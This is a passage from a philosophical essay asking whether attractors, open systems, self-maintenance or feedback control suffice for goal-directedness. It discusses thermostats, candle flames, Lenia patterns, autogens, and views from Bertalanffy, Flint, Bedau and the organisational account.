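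A better version of Nagel's condition would therefore require that we can break the link between the disturbance and the correction while the source of the correction keeps working. The thermostat meets this condition, but the marble and Bedau's pendulums, including the one connected to the bridge, do not. But this is the same test as sealing the thermometer in a box, and it identifies controllers, so anyone who adopts it has given up the claim that an attractor is enough.

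### Reaching the same end without a controller

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who founded general system theory, thought that organisms regulate themselves mainly without special feedback mechanisms. He based this view on *open systems*, which exchange matter with their surroundings. The tub with the running tap and the open drain is an open system, and its water settles at 20 centimetres whether it starts empty or full, while a tub with the plug in and the tap off stays at whatever depth we fill it to. Bertalanffy used the term *equifinality* for reaching the same final state from different starting states. For example, organisms of the same species can grow to the same final size from different starting sizes.

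*On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* traces Bertalanffy's argument with cybernetics to 1951. He held that the basic kind of regulation comes from many processes acting on one another throughout the organism. Feedback and homeostasis, in his view, depend on fixed, "machine-like" structures, which come later in both individual growth and evolution. He reasoned that a body, unlike a machine, is always breaking down and rebuilding its parts, so only the order of its processes is permanent. Fixed mechanisms make the organism more efficient but narrow the range of changes it can cope with. He therefore thought a feedback model suited the control of body temperature and an open-system model suited growth and metabolism.

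Ashby's broad definition of feedback blurs this distinction. It requires only that two parts affect each other, and Bertalanffy's own equations contain feedback in that sense. Bertalanffy was right under the narrower definition, because a system can converge on one state with no sensor and no fixed machinery for correcting errors, as the tub does.

It is hard to treat convergence as a sign of a goal, because a covered cup of coffee reaches room temperature whether it starts at 90 degrees or at 60, even though it exchanges no matter with its surroundings. Bertalanffy described feedback and open-system regulation as two classes of "directiveness", but equifinality doesn't distinguish the growth of an animal from the cooling of a drink.

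### Attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen still treats a goal as an attractor, but requires it to lie far from thermodynamic equilibrium, a state that has no net flow of energy or matter and would last if we sealed the system off. A marble at rest in a bowl is at equilibrium, but a living body isn't, because it keeps its organisation only by taking in food and giving off heat.

The restriction excludes the marble, and also death, since a corpse drifts towards equilibrium. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) justify it on the grounds that reaching and keeping a goal state takes active intervention, and therefore a continuing supply of energy. They contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. Heylighen argues that the older criteria then follow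 from the attractor, because a system within the basin automatically compensates for deviations. He uses this to explain equifinality, plasticity, persistence and negative feedback, as well as concerted action, in which several parts work towards the same end.

A candle flame is a good test of this proposal. It settles to about the same size whether someone lights it with a match or with another candle. It straightens after a draught bends it, but a hard puff pushes it out of its basin and it goes out. It lasts only as long as it burns fuel. Its parts also act together, since the heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat turns the liquid into the vapour that burns. The flame even has negative feedback, because when the wick gets too long, its tip curls into the flame's hot edge and burns away. A whirlpool over a drain meets most of the same criteria, since it needs a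 constant flow and re-forms after someone stirs it.

A defender could reply that the flame does have a goal, which is to keep burning. Busseniers and colleagues come close to this view. They adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, and they allow that even a chemical substance in a network of reactions can have the goal of remaining there. They care most about whether the network maintains itself, meaning that its reactions can all run without using up more of any substance than they make.

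They illustrate this with a network of two reactions. One turns two molecules of *a* into one of *b*, and the other turns one *b* back into one *a*. Each substance is made from the other, but the network still runs down. Eight molecules of *a* become four of *b*, which become four of *a* and then two of *b*, and soon too little is left to react. If a single *a* were enough to make a *b*, the network could maintain itself.

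Requiring a system to be away from equilibrium doesn't exclude simpler cases. The water in the tub stays at 20 centimetres only while 12 litres a minute flow through it, and the room beside the tank stays at 18 degrees only while 1,800 watts flow through it. Physicists often reserve "far from equilibrium" for states in which the flows aren't proportional to the differences that drive them. Requiring this stricter sense would exclude the room but not the flame or the whirlpool, and it has no obvious connection with having a goal.

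Requiring self-maintenance works better for the tub and the room, because it excludes both. Deep water doesn't turn on the tap, whereas a flame's heat brings it more fuel. But the requirement also excludes a thermostat, which doesn't make its own furnace or gas. Busseniers and colleagues can accept this, because they regard the goals of thermostats and similar devices as imposed by designers and look for goals that arise within a system. Their criterion groups organisms with flames and separates both from heaters. It may be useful for studying the origin of life, but it addresses a different question from the earlier one about the thermostat and the marble.

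### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint counts the marble as an *optimizing system*, which he defines as a system that tends to move from any state in a broad basin towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved in the process. For example, builders, bricks, food and a blueprint sealed in a chamber form one system whose target is a finished house. If someone removes a wall, the builders put up another.

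Another of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If a programmer overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. But the basin is smaller than Flint suggests. He includes every number the computer can store, but with his code, a guess of −1 leads to the negative square root, and a guess of 30 produces larger and larger errors until the program breaks down.

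The definition excludes billiard balls rolling around a table, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the cap keeps water in but a drop placed outside doesn't go back in. A ball in a valley qualifies because it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley. Flint calls it a weak case of optimization and offers three measures for comparing it with stronger ones.

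*Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. For example, a robot moving a vase is easy to separate from the vase, but a growing tree doesn't divide like this. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. A few changes in the robot's memory will make it take the vase somewhere else, but one would have to change the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of another shape.

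Flint then adds a robot to the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball on its own stops there, but the robot can lift it over. The robot makes the system more robust, but also fragile in new ways. Cutting a wire or altering one bit of memory may disable the robot, and reversing a sign in its program may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint sees a continuum between the ball on its own and the ball with a capable robot.

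Of his measures, retargetability matters most here, and the two rooms differ greatly in it. Turning the heater's dial up one degree takes no heat and eventually makes the room 0.9 degrees warmer. To get the same result with the tank, someone has to heat the water by one degree, which takes about 58 kilowatt-hours. The tank is the more robust source of heat, since it has no wires to cut and very cold weather doesn't drive it to a limit as it does the heater. Duality doesn't separate the two cases, because it is as easy to point to the tank as to the heater.

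High retargetability isn't proof of a controller, though. Suppose a marble rests in the middle of a dish 40 centimetres across and only 2 millimetres deep. Slipping a 4-millimetre stack of coins under one edge moves the marble's resting place by about 10 centimetres. But a sideways push of a hundredth of the marble's weight moves it just as far, because the dish's shallowness makes the marble easy to disturb as well as retarget. The heated room doesn't have this weakness. Moving its temperature by one degree takes an extra 1,000 watts, yet turning the dial with a finger moves it nearly as much. A system that is easy to retarget and hard to push is a much better candidate for a controller than one with only one of these properties.

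A review published with the essay objects that Flint has only described an attractor. It adds that "despite perturbations" is redundant, since a perturbed system that is still inside its basin must converge. This is correct, because Flint's system already includes everything a disturbance could change. On this reading, attractors are trivial optimizers, and the definition includes bacteria spreading an infection and a climate that keeps warming by itself. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, so that it can bring about its result in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

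Requiring learning would exclude the marble, but it would also exclude an ordinary thermostat. The requirement belongs in a theory of intelligent agents, which was the reviewer's concern, but it is too strict for the simplest goals. The complaint about the definition is still fair. Flint's three measures are more useful than the definition itself because they let us say how one attractor differs from another.

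### Patterns that turn away from blank regions

Lenia, a simulation that Bert Chan introduced in 2019, shows how much an attractor can do by itself. It is a grid of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's number based on a weighted average of the numbers around it. Some starting arrangements produce a blob that keeps its shape as it glides across the grid. The shape is an attractor because the blob returns to it after slight damage.

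Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, chose four of these patterns and blanked out parts of the grid. The cells in a blank region drop out of their neighbours' averages, and the rule gives the remaining cells more weight to compensate. Each pattern started in the centre of each of ten layouts of blank regions, facing in each of 360 directions, for a total of 14,400 runs of up to 2,000 steps. Nobody had designed the patterns to cope with blank regions, which can destroy a pattern or turn it into something else.

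Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blank regions. O2u, which survived longest on average, travelled straight until a blank region came within the range over which its cells take averages. If the region was ahead on the right, O2u curved to the left, more sharply as it got closer. K6s and K4s often slid along the edges of the regions, but after some frontal encounters K4s collapsed into a pulsing shape and came out travelling the opposite way. The fourth pattern, S1s, broke up when it met a blank region.

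To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a small blank spot at each active cell of each pattern in turn, and recorded whether the pattern recovered and which direction it then moved. They counted a pattern as recovered when the values of its active cells again resembled those of undisturbed copies. Patterns generally turned away from the side with the spot. They turned sharply only when they became badly distorted and recovered slowly, and the places where a spot caused a sharp turn were next to places where a spot destroyed the pattern.

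Cool and colleagues' explanation is that the pattern returns to its shape but not to its heading, which they call partial equifinality. A marble in a long, level gutter behaves similarly. If you push it up the side at an angle, it returns to the bottom, but further along. The rules of Lenia are the same in every direction, so a pattern's shape is equally stable whichever way it faces, and a disturbance can leave it with a new heading. Partial equifinality isn't enough for avoidance, since S1s could also face any way but seldom recovered from damage to its front. Cool and colleagues also note that nothing guaranteed that the other patterns would turn away from a blank region rather than towards it.

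The study is good evidence that a system can avoid obstacles without any part that detects danger or represents safety. An observer who sees a system steer around obstacles should therefore be slow to infer that it has a controller for steering. The study is weaker evidence that the patterns have a goal, because a ball that bounces off a wall also ends up moving away from it. O2u begins to turn before its body reaches the blank region because its cells' averages include areas beyond its body, but magnets also repel each other without touching.

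A blank region withholds information, but it also changes how nearby cells grow. Suppose a cell at the front of a pattern takes an average with half the weight on the pattern, where the mean value is 0.2, and half on the empty space ahead, so its average is 0.1. If we blank out the empty half, the average becomes 0.2, as though the space ahead contained more of the pattern. The turn may therefore result only from this push on one side. The survival times also don't measure turning alone, because K6s turned only weakly but could survive long periods next to blank regions.

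Cool and colleagues tentatively suggest that the goal of each pattern is to persist in its recognisable form. They object to Heylighen's restriction because Lenia has no quantity that corresponds to energy, and they quote him as justifying the restriction by what "we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". They would rather place all systems on one scale according to the complexity of their attractors, with the ball in a bowl near the bottom. Asking for more than an intuition is reasonable, but complexity is a poor replacement because it would rank Bedau's pendulum, with the rubber band, the magnet and the traffic on the bridge, well above a thermostat.

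### Two processes that limit each other

In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and the philosopher Miguel García-Valdecasas distinguish processes by what makes them stop. They call a process *terminal* if it runs until some quantity can go no further under conditions set from outside. Frozen food left on a table warms until it reaches room temperature, and sugar spreads through tea until it is equally concentrated everywhere. The marble's descent is clearly terminal too. A *target-directed* process ends at a state that depends on conditions inside the system, and it does work to reach a state that things would not have settled into by themselves. Their examples include lifting an object onto a shelf and putting on a coat to keep in body heat.

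Deacon and García-Valdecasas also count whirlpools as terminal, along with the regular cells of rising and sinking oil that form in an evenly heated pan. These *self-organizing* processes create order without anyone imposing it, but they give three reasons why the order isn't directed at a target. First, it speeds up the flow that uses up the difference it depends on, such as one in temperature. Second, its form comes from that difference and from the material, not from any individual that persists through the changes. Third, it can spread only by disturbing what lies next to it, so it can't reproduce. The first reason doesn't fit every whirlpool. Swirling the water in an upturned bottle does empty it faster, but in an open tub the core of air takes up part of the drain and can slow the flow. This exception doesn't affect the other two reasons.

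Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that two self-organizing processes can become target-directed if each supplies what the other needs and also stops it from running to its end. Their model is a simple virus-like capsule, the *autogen*, which would work as follows:

1. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the formation of the other from molecules in the surrounding liquid, so both become more plentiful.
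2. The reactions also produce molecules that fit together into a shell, as the protein coat of a virus does.
3. The shell grows fastest where these molecules are most concentrated, which is around the catalysts, so it tends to enclose them.
4. Inside the closed shell, the catalysts can't drift apart or reach fresh ingredients, so the reactions stop before they have used up everything outside.
5. If the shell breaks where there are enough ingredients, the reactions start again and make more shell molecules, until the capsule closes. If the pieces have scattered, two capsules may form instead of one.

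Alone, the catalysts would use up their ingredients or drift apart, and the shell would stop growing when too few loose molecules remained. In a candle flame, burning and melting also supply each other, but neither stops the other before the wax is gone. The autogen therefore gives a principled reason for separating self-repair from burning, which Heylighen's restriction doesn't do. The two criteria give opposite answers because a burning candle is far from equilibrium but has no target in the sense of Deacon and García-Valdecasas, whereas a closed autogen has reached its target and needs no continuing supply of energy to stay there.

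The closed capsule is still an attractor, with a basin made up of broken capsules in a suitable liquid. The model adds a requirement about where the attractor comes from. But the autogen has no sensor. A break in the shell restarts the reactions by letting the ingredients in, just as deeper water in the tub speeds up the outflow. If the autogen has a goal, then controllers are not the only simple systems with goals.

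Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe the autogen's disposition to repair itself as oriented to the future. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is more careful. It describes minimal goal-directedness in organisms as a bias towards preserving the conditions of their own continued existence, and distinguishes this from anticipation. A system can return to a state that keeps it going without anticipating what comes next. The autogen fits this description, because its structure makes future capsules more likely but nothing in it differs according to what is going to happen.

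They also claim that the target has "intrinsic value" for the autogen. This needs a separate argument, because the repair of a capsule doesn't show that repair is good for it. Bedau makes the same point about a whirlpool in a bath. It needs a constant inflow of water to last, but he argues that the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests and can't be better or worse off. He thinks a plant can, and admits that a theory of value would have to explain the difference. We would also need such a theory to tell whether an autogen can be better or worse off.

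Bedau believes the marble isn't directed at a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. He imagines a creature whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object rolls to the bottom as it would in any bowl, but its return now helps the creature stay upright, and the organ is part of a goal-directed system. Value can't be the whole answer, since a thermostat left on in an abandoned house still corrects the temperature though it benefits nobody. Bedau allows for such cases by also accepting benefits that somebody only intended. His example of the creature is still a strong objection to the view that an attractor is enough, because the organ has exactly the same attractor as an ordinary bowl.

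## Judging whether feedback control is enough for a goal

Suppose a system passes every test for control. It is then a controller, and we can still ask whether it has a goal.

People who offer feedback as a model of purpose may be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that feedback explains directed behaviour, meaning how a system reaches a certain state and stays near it despite disturbances. A thermostat is enough to establish this. The strong claim is that feedback explains having a purpose, so that anything with a working feedback loop has a goal, just as a hunting cat does. Rosenblueth and colleagues seemed to make the strong claim in 1943 when they called some machines, such as the target-seeking torpedo, "intrinsically purposeful". Some objections to their essay count against only one of these claims.

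### The compass needle

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions covered far too much. The essay defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that a motionless object would then behave whenever other things moved around it, as a signpost does when cars pass. The essay also counted behaviour as purposeful as long as one could interpret it as directed to a final condition. One of Taylor's examples of behaviour that fits this definition was a compass needle swinging back to north after a push.

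In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything they had written, but they conceded his point about the needle. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990), they classed the needle's motion as passive but still thought it desirable to call the motion purposeful, with the needle's resting direction as its goal.

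This concession was unnecessary. The 1943 definition allowed only active behaviour to be purposeful, which excluded the marble. If a passive needle has a purpose, so does the marble. The reply could have been that the needle isn't under feedback control, because the magnetic field turns it directly, much as the wind turns a weathervane. A ship's autopilot, by contrast, reads a compass and moves the rudder. A small magnet held beside that compass makes the ship change course, although the magnet's pull on the ship is negligible. Taylor's needle is a good counterexample to the 1943 definition of purpose, but not to one that requires a sensor and a correction.

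Taylor also argued that talk of purpose was superfluous, because ordinary causes could explain everything the machines did. In a feedback device, he wrote, the effects of its behaviour become causes of its later behaviour. Von Glasersfeld objects that the same effect doesn't always lead to the same behaviour, since the device responds to the relation between a signal and a reference value. That is true. For example, a reading of 18 degrees turns a furnace on if the dial is at 20 but not if it is at 16. But the position of the dial is also an ordinary cause, so Taylor was right that ordinary causes can explain what the machines do. This doesn't undermine the modest claim, which is itself an explanation by ordinary causes. Someone who makes the strong claim, however, has to say what calling the loop purposeful adds.

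*The Engineering of Purpose* opens with an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it. It makes very little difference if we want to know how the car keeps following the man when he dodges. But the car's path doesn't show whose purpose it was to kill him. To find that out, a detective would question the driver in one case and look for whoever set the controls in the other.

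### The cat at the empty mousehole

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties. In one, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and may wait there for an hour, though there is no mouse behind it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal as a relation to some other object or event, and had written that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal. But here there is no mouse for the cat to be related to or to receive signals from.

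Their wording suits a torpedo that follows the sound of a ship, but it doesn't even suit a thermostat. A thermostat's signal comes from the room at its current temperature, not from the goal of 20 degrees, and the standard of comparison is already in the device. A thermostat set to 40 degrees will run a weak furnace all day even if the house never reaches that temperature. The cat could likewise be comparing what it sees and smells with its own standard. Barandiaran and Rama give similar cases in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A migrating bird still flies to a breeding ground that climate change has made useless, and a musician may go on training for a concert hall that has been demolished.

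So feedback can explain how a goal guides behaviour when the thing aimed at doesn't exist. It is harder to explain why the cat's standard concerns mice in particular. We know that a thermostat's dial stands for 20 degrees because a manufacturer printed the number there and matched it to the thermometer, but nobody labelled the states of the cat's brain. Anyone who makes the strong claim needs a theory of what such an inner state is about, and the feedback loop alone doesn't supply one.

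The other difficulty Scheffler raised is that the same behaviour can fit several goals equally well. If the cat waits long enough, it may get a mouse, or its owner may bring it a bowl of cream. We can't tell which the cat is waiting for just by watching it.

A feedback theorist can use experiments, not just observation, to find out which variable a system controls. Okasha retells the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down over the day. This keeps the light around them fairly constant, and Wright thought that it also kept their oxygen supply constant, because the supply varies with sunlight. Experiments with artificial lamps can separate the two. If the plankton follow the lamps, they are controlling the light.

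But such experiments tend to place the goal further inside the system. Warming a thermostat's thermometer by hand shows that the device keeps the reading steady while the room goes cold. If the thermometer is a metal strip that bends as it warms, pressing on it with a pencil shows that the device keeps the bend steady while the strip's temperature changes. We can repeat this until we reach the last quantity before the comparison. By the same reasoning, the cat is trying to get certain perceptions rather than a mouse. Powers accepted this consequence and based his theory on it. Most people would say that the cat wants the mouse, and that a perfect illusion of one would not give the cat what it wants.

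Which description we choose hardly matters for the modest claim, because the perception and the mouse normally occur together. It matters a good deal for the strong claim, because the variable the loop controls may not be what we would ordinarily call the goal.

### A loop that is good for nobody

Bedau argues mostly against definitions of goals in terms of outward behaviour. In a footnote he adds that definitions in terms of internal structure, such as feedback loops, face "analogous conclusions". His pendulum examples don't show this, because none of the pendulums has a sensor. His positive proposal does apply to feedback, because he thinks a thing is goal-directed only if its behaviour is good for something, or at least if someone intended it to be. He counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed, and points out that its self-regulation benefits the engine's users.

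Suppose a storm in a scrapyard connects a thermometer, an amplifier and a heater so that they hold a shed at 20 degrees. Nobody designed the arrangement or knows about it, and nothing lives in the shed. The heater passes every test for control, just as a manufactured one would. Bedau would have to deny that it has a goal, while anyone making the strong claim would have to say that it has one. They would agree about everything the heater will do, so their disagreement is not about the modest claim, and no further experiment on the heater could settle it.

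For Bedau, something is good for a beneficiary if it promotes or is part of the beneficiary's own interests, regardless of what anyone else values. The beneficiary does not need feelings or desires, so water can be good for a plant.

Bedau responds to the objection that science has no place for values. He says that he isn't talking about justice or duty, and that we can find out by observation whether a plant is healthy. This is a good reply for plants. He also allows that someone who thinks we project values onto nature could accept his link between goals and value, and conclude that we project goals too. His proposal therefore doesn't settle whether goals are objective.

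He presents value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and it clearly can't replace feedback. A pond may settle at a depth that suits the frogs in it, but it isn't directed at that depth, because it has no controller. Requiring both a benefit and a controller would exclude the pond and also the heater in the scrapyard, which provides no benefit, while still counting the governor as directed at a goal. Whether a loop has a goal would then depend partly on facts outside the loop.

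### The user's set point

When a thermostat does benefit someone, that person usually chose the temperature. Von Glasersfeld points out that the user of a device always sets its reference value, and he is willing to call the result the purpose in the mechanism. He borrows the phrase from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who distinguished the purpose *for* a system from the purpose *in* it. For example, suppose someone tired of buying matches designs a cigarette lighter. Lighting cigarettes is first the designer's purpose for the lighter, and once the lighter exists, lighting cigarettes is also the purpose in it.

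Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks this is why feedback can't explain purpose. A knife has an *extrinsic* purpose, which it gets from its maker or user. Organisms appear to have *intrinsic* purposes, because they grow, repair themselves and survive through their own activity. Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent that we can ascribe it to, and that cybernetic accounts leave out the agent.

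Rosenblueth and colleagues used "intrinsically" differently, to contrast the torpedo with a clock, which has a designer's purpose but no final condition to reach, and with a roulette wheel, which they described as designed "precisely for purposelessness". Von Glasersfeld replies that the wheel does serve a purpose, because it is meant to produce random numbers and its owners would consider it a costly failure if it didn't. He is right about the wheel, but the torpedo still differs from it because it steers towards something, even though the navy sets its goal.

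When an employer tells a caretaker to keep a building at 20 degrees, the caretaker then has that goal, although somebody else chose the number. A defender of the strong claim might use this case to argue that it doesn't matter where a goal comes from. But unlike the thermostat, the caretaker took on the goal for a reason, such as a wage, and can refuse it or point out that 20 degrees is too cold for the orchids.

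Engineers use "error" to mean the gap between the measured value and the set point, so a wrongly chosen set point doesn't count as an error. If the owner sets the thermostat to 12 degrees by mistake, the error is zero when the house is at 12 degrees, even though the owner is shivering. The setting is wrong only by the standard of what the owner needs, and nothing in the loop represents that standard. Feedback explains how a system meets a standard, but it doesn't explain what makes that standard the right one.

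A second loop could adjust the first one's reference value, and Powers thought that the nervous system has many such levels. But we can then ask what sets the reference value at the top level. An animal has no user to set it, so the objection about users applies to thermostats and torpedoes but not to animals. We still have to explain what makes some body temperatures right for an animal and others wrong.

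### Norms from the organism's own upkeep

On the *organisational account*, the answer lies in how organisms maintain themselves. Nahas and Sachs explain this in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* using the idea of a *constraint*, something that channels energy into useful work. A cannon barrel is a constraint because it directs the energy of the explosion into throwing the ball. People have to replace barrels when they wear out, but an organism uses some of the energy it takes in to rebuild its own constraints. The heart, for example, pumps blood through the liver and lungs, which help keep the heart alive. Supporters of the account call this mutual maintenance *closure of constraints*.

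The circle provides a standard for what a part ought to do. Barandiaran and Rama, who also hold a version of the account, explain that the heart ought to pump, and at a certain rate, because the other organs depend on it to maintain themselves. The right rate varies with the state of the body, as it does for breathing. Someone who has been holding their breath for two minutes, for example, needs to breathe faster than usual.

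A temperature can be wrong for a body in the sense that it threatens the body's survival, and no user has to choose that standard. If a person's core temperature falls to about 30°C, shivering stops and the heart is in danger, so the cold damages the system that should correct it. A house, by contrast, can stay at 12°C for years without harm to its thermostat.

Some devices come close to this. A spacecraft heater may keep the battery that powers it from freezing, so if the heater fails once, it can never start again. Its survival depends on its own activity, although it doesn't rebuild any of its parts. Supporters of the account can exclude the heater by requiring that a system's parts produce one another, but a device that replaced some of its own parts would be harder to classify.

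Self-maintenance also may not explain every goal. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, distinguishes two versions of the account. The minimal version concerns the upkeep of a stable organisation. Cuciniello thinks that this version explains purpose in terms of ordinary causes, but reduces it to physiological self-maintenance. A Pacific salmon swims up its home river to spawn and then dies. Reaching the river is a clear example of a goal, but it does nothing for the fish's own upkeep. A defender could count parents and offspring as one larger organisation, but then the standard would no longer come from the upkeep of the individual fish.

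The other version adds regulation, by which an organism changes its organisation as it adapts and develops. It covers more of biology, but Cuciniello argues that it struggles to explain purpose in natural terms. We can see why in a tadpole, whose tail helps keep it alive until its body breaks the tail down as it turns into a frog. If we judge this change by whether it maintains the tadpole's present organisation, losing the tail is damage. If we judge it by whether it helps produce a frog, we are again explaining it by a state that doesn't exist yet, unless we can find something in the tadpole that stands in for that state.

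Cuciniello also takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Thomas Teufel. An organism is supposed to be both the cause and the effect of its parts. Yesterday's body produced some of today's cells, but it consisted of partly different material. If that makes it a different whole from today's body, one thing has produced another, which is ordinary causation with no circle. If it is the same whole, it seems to be the cause of its own causes. Teufel suggests that defining the whole as something other than the sum of its parts could avoid the dilemma, but he thinks this can't be done.

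Teufel's standard of sameness is so strict that nobody could keep a house in repair, because replacing a roof tile would produce a different house. A stable organism seems to count as the same organism if its pattern lasts while its material changes. This answer works less well for the tadpole, whose pattern changes too.

### How an action starts and ends

Feedback does little to explain why a process begins, which the biologist Ernst Mayr considered more important than how the process is corrected. According to Okasha, Mayr accepted that feedback often helps a process reach its end despite disturbances, but held that it only improves precision. For Mayr, the mechanism that starts a process makes it goal-directed, and that mechanism exists because of a program. On this view, a snake's strike can have a goal although it is too fast for feedback to correct. But starting on a program isn't enough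 either. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, and few people would say it has a goal.

Barandiaran and Rama require more of an action at each stage. It must begin as an action towards the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note while walking down the street bends down in order to pick it up, but wasn't walking in order to find it. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for small disturbances, such as stones on the pavement, and to change its method if something blocks the way.

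They regard the ending as perhaps the most critical stage. After a success, the agent should move on to something else. After a failure, it should adjust and try again, as a darts player does, or try another method, or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense in light of the first. In their example, a party guest who wants ginger ale looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, goes out to a shop, and finally gets some at a café. Each failure leads to the next attempt because all the attempts are ways to get the same drink. Endless repetition doesn't count as pursuing a goal unless the goal calls for it, as it may when someone knocks on a door. A faulty washing machine that keeps running the same program, for example, isn't pursuing a goal.

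An ordinary thermostat meets these conditions poorly. It compensates for disturbances, but if the gas valve jams, it calls for heat indefinitely, like the washing machine. A better heating system could detect the fault and switch to an electric heater. If that failed too, it could give up on warming the house and drain the pipes before they froze. Its behaviour would then meet the conditions from beginning to end.

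Barandiaran and Rama would still not accept the better heating system, because they think success and failure must matter to the agent. A robot may stop when its task is complete without the completion mattering to it. In their view, an action matters because it belongs to a network of habits that the agent must maintain to remain what it is. This is self-maintenance again, applied to habits instead of organs. The conditions on starting, adjusting and stopping describe purposeful action well, but only the self-maintenance requirement excludes the heating system.

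The conditions also suit actions better than regulation. Barandiaran and Rama question whether an agent that carries on after reaching its goal was directed at the goal at all, but an animal must keep itself warm for as long as it lives. Their theory is about behaviour that involves movement and perception, so this isn't a flaw in it, but we can't use their conditions to decide whether the body's control of its temperature has a goal.

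### How far ahead a system looks

The guest at the party can also think about the café before going there. Some researchers propose grading goal-directedness by this ability, using the *free energy principle*, a mathematical theory of how systems such as organisms persist. The theory describes a system as having a model that assigns probabilities to what it may observe. The *surprise* of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of one half gives a surprise of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

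A simple system lowers its free energy only in the present. A system whose model has more *temporal depth* can also choose between actions by estimating how much free energy to expect after each one. On this proposal, a goal in the fullest sense is an intended future state, which may never come about. People, unlike the weather, can have such goals. Less sophisticated systems may still be goal-directed in a weaker sense.

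This fits the cat at the empty mousehole, if the cat expects a mouse. It also separates a thermostat, which responds to the present reading, from a person who lights the stove at four because guests are coming at six. But some heating controllers also act in advance, using a weather forecast to simulate the next day's temperatures and work out the cheapest time to heat. The owner still decides how warm the house should be. Shivering, in contrast, serves the animal that shivers but needs no forecast.

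Temporal depth therefore measures foresight, and we can't tell from foresight whose goal it is. Foresight is also hard to establish in practice, because we can describe a system mathematically as if it were predicting something even when no part of it does so. To show that a system really looks ahead, we would have to find the part that simulates the future, as we can in a Smith predictor.

### Doubts about purposes in biology

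So far we have assumed that organisms have goals and asked what thermostats lack. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne questioned that assumption in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology in 2025. According to Cuciniello, they object to the idea that a whole organism controls its behaviour or development. They argue that particular parts, such as neurons or genes, are in control when an animal escapes from a predator or a yeast cell goes through its cycle. They hold that saying "the whole system" controls a process is not even a well-formed causal claim.

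This warning is useful because when we say that an animal regulates its temperature, we should be able to say which sensors and muscles are involved. It also suits feedback, which explains control by how particular parts affect one another. But control need not come from a single part. Romanovsky's account of body temperature has several loops, and a statement about the animal covers all of them rather than just one.

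Nahas and Sachs describe a view that would support such statements about the whole animal. On this view, we can define agency by how an organism deals with its surroundings, without first saying how its parts work. Similarly, viscosity is a real property of honey, and physicists can define and use it without mentioning molecules. This comparison shows that it can be legitimate to describe the whole, but not that the whole does any controlling beyond what its parts do together. DiFrisco and Gawne deny that it does, but concede that the organisational account may be a defensible way of treating organisms as wholes, though they play down its talk of purpose.

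Other sceptics think we project goals onto organisms because we have goals ourselves. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield held that the core idea of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes that arise from states sufficiently like wanting. Nagel answered that nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield may be right that biologists' talk of goals is partly anthropomorphic. Such talk could still be useful if treating an organism as though it wanted something helps biologists predict what it will do.

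If either kind of sceptic is right, the strong claim is doubtful even for animals, because feedback can't explain purposes that organisms don't have. The modest claim would be unaffected. An animal would still shiver when its blood cooled and stop when it warmed, and we would need the sensors, the muscles and the loop between them to explain why.

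## Deciding what role a part plays

We can explain an animal's shivering by its sensors, its muscles and the loop between them only if we know which part does which job. It is easy to assign these jobs wrongly, because nearly everything in a system that returns to some state contributes to the return. A bowl affects where a marble rolling in it ends up, just as a thermostat affects how warm a room gets.

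We can say a part corrects an error when it responds to a measurement of the variable and its response brings the variable back. If the variable returns but no part or group of parts works like this, we can say only that the whole system converges.

### Three interventions on a part

To find out which description fits, we can do three things to a part while leaving the rest of the system alone:

1. Hold its output fixed, then disturb the variable and see whether the system still resists.
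2. Feed it a false input and see what happens to the variable.
3. Alter its setting, if it has one, and see where the variable settles and how strongly the system resists disturbances afterwards.

In the heated room example, the room is at 18 degrees, the outside is at 0 degrees, and the heater gives out 1,800 watts. The thermometer is the sensor and the heater is the actuator. Between them, a *comparator* subtracts the thermometer's reading from the dial setting of 20 degrees and sends the error to the heater.

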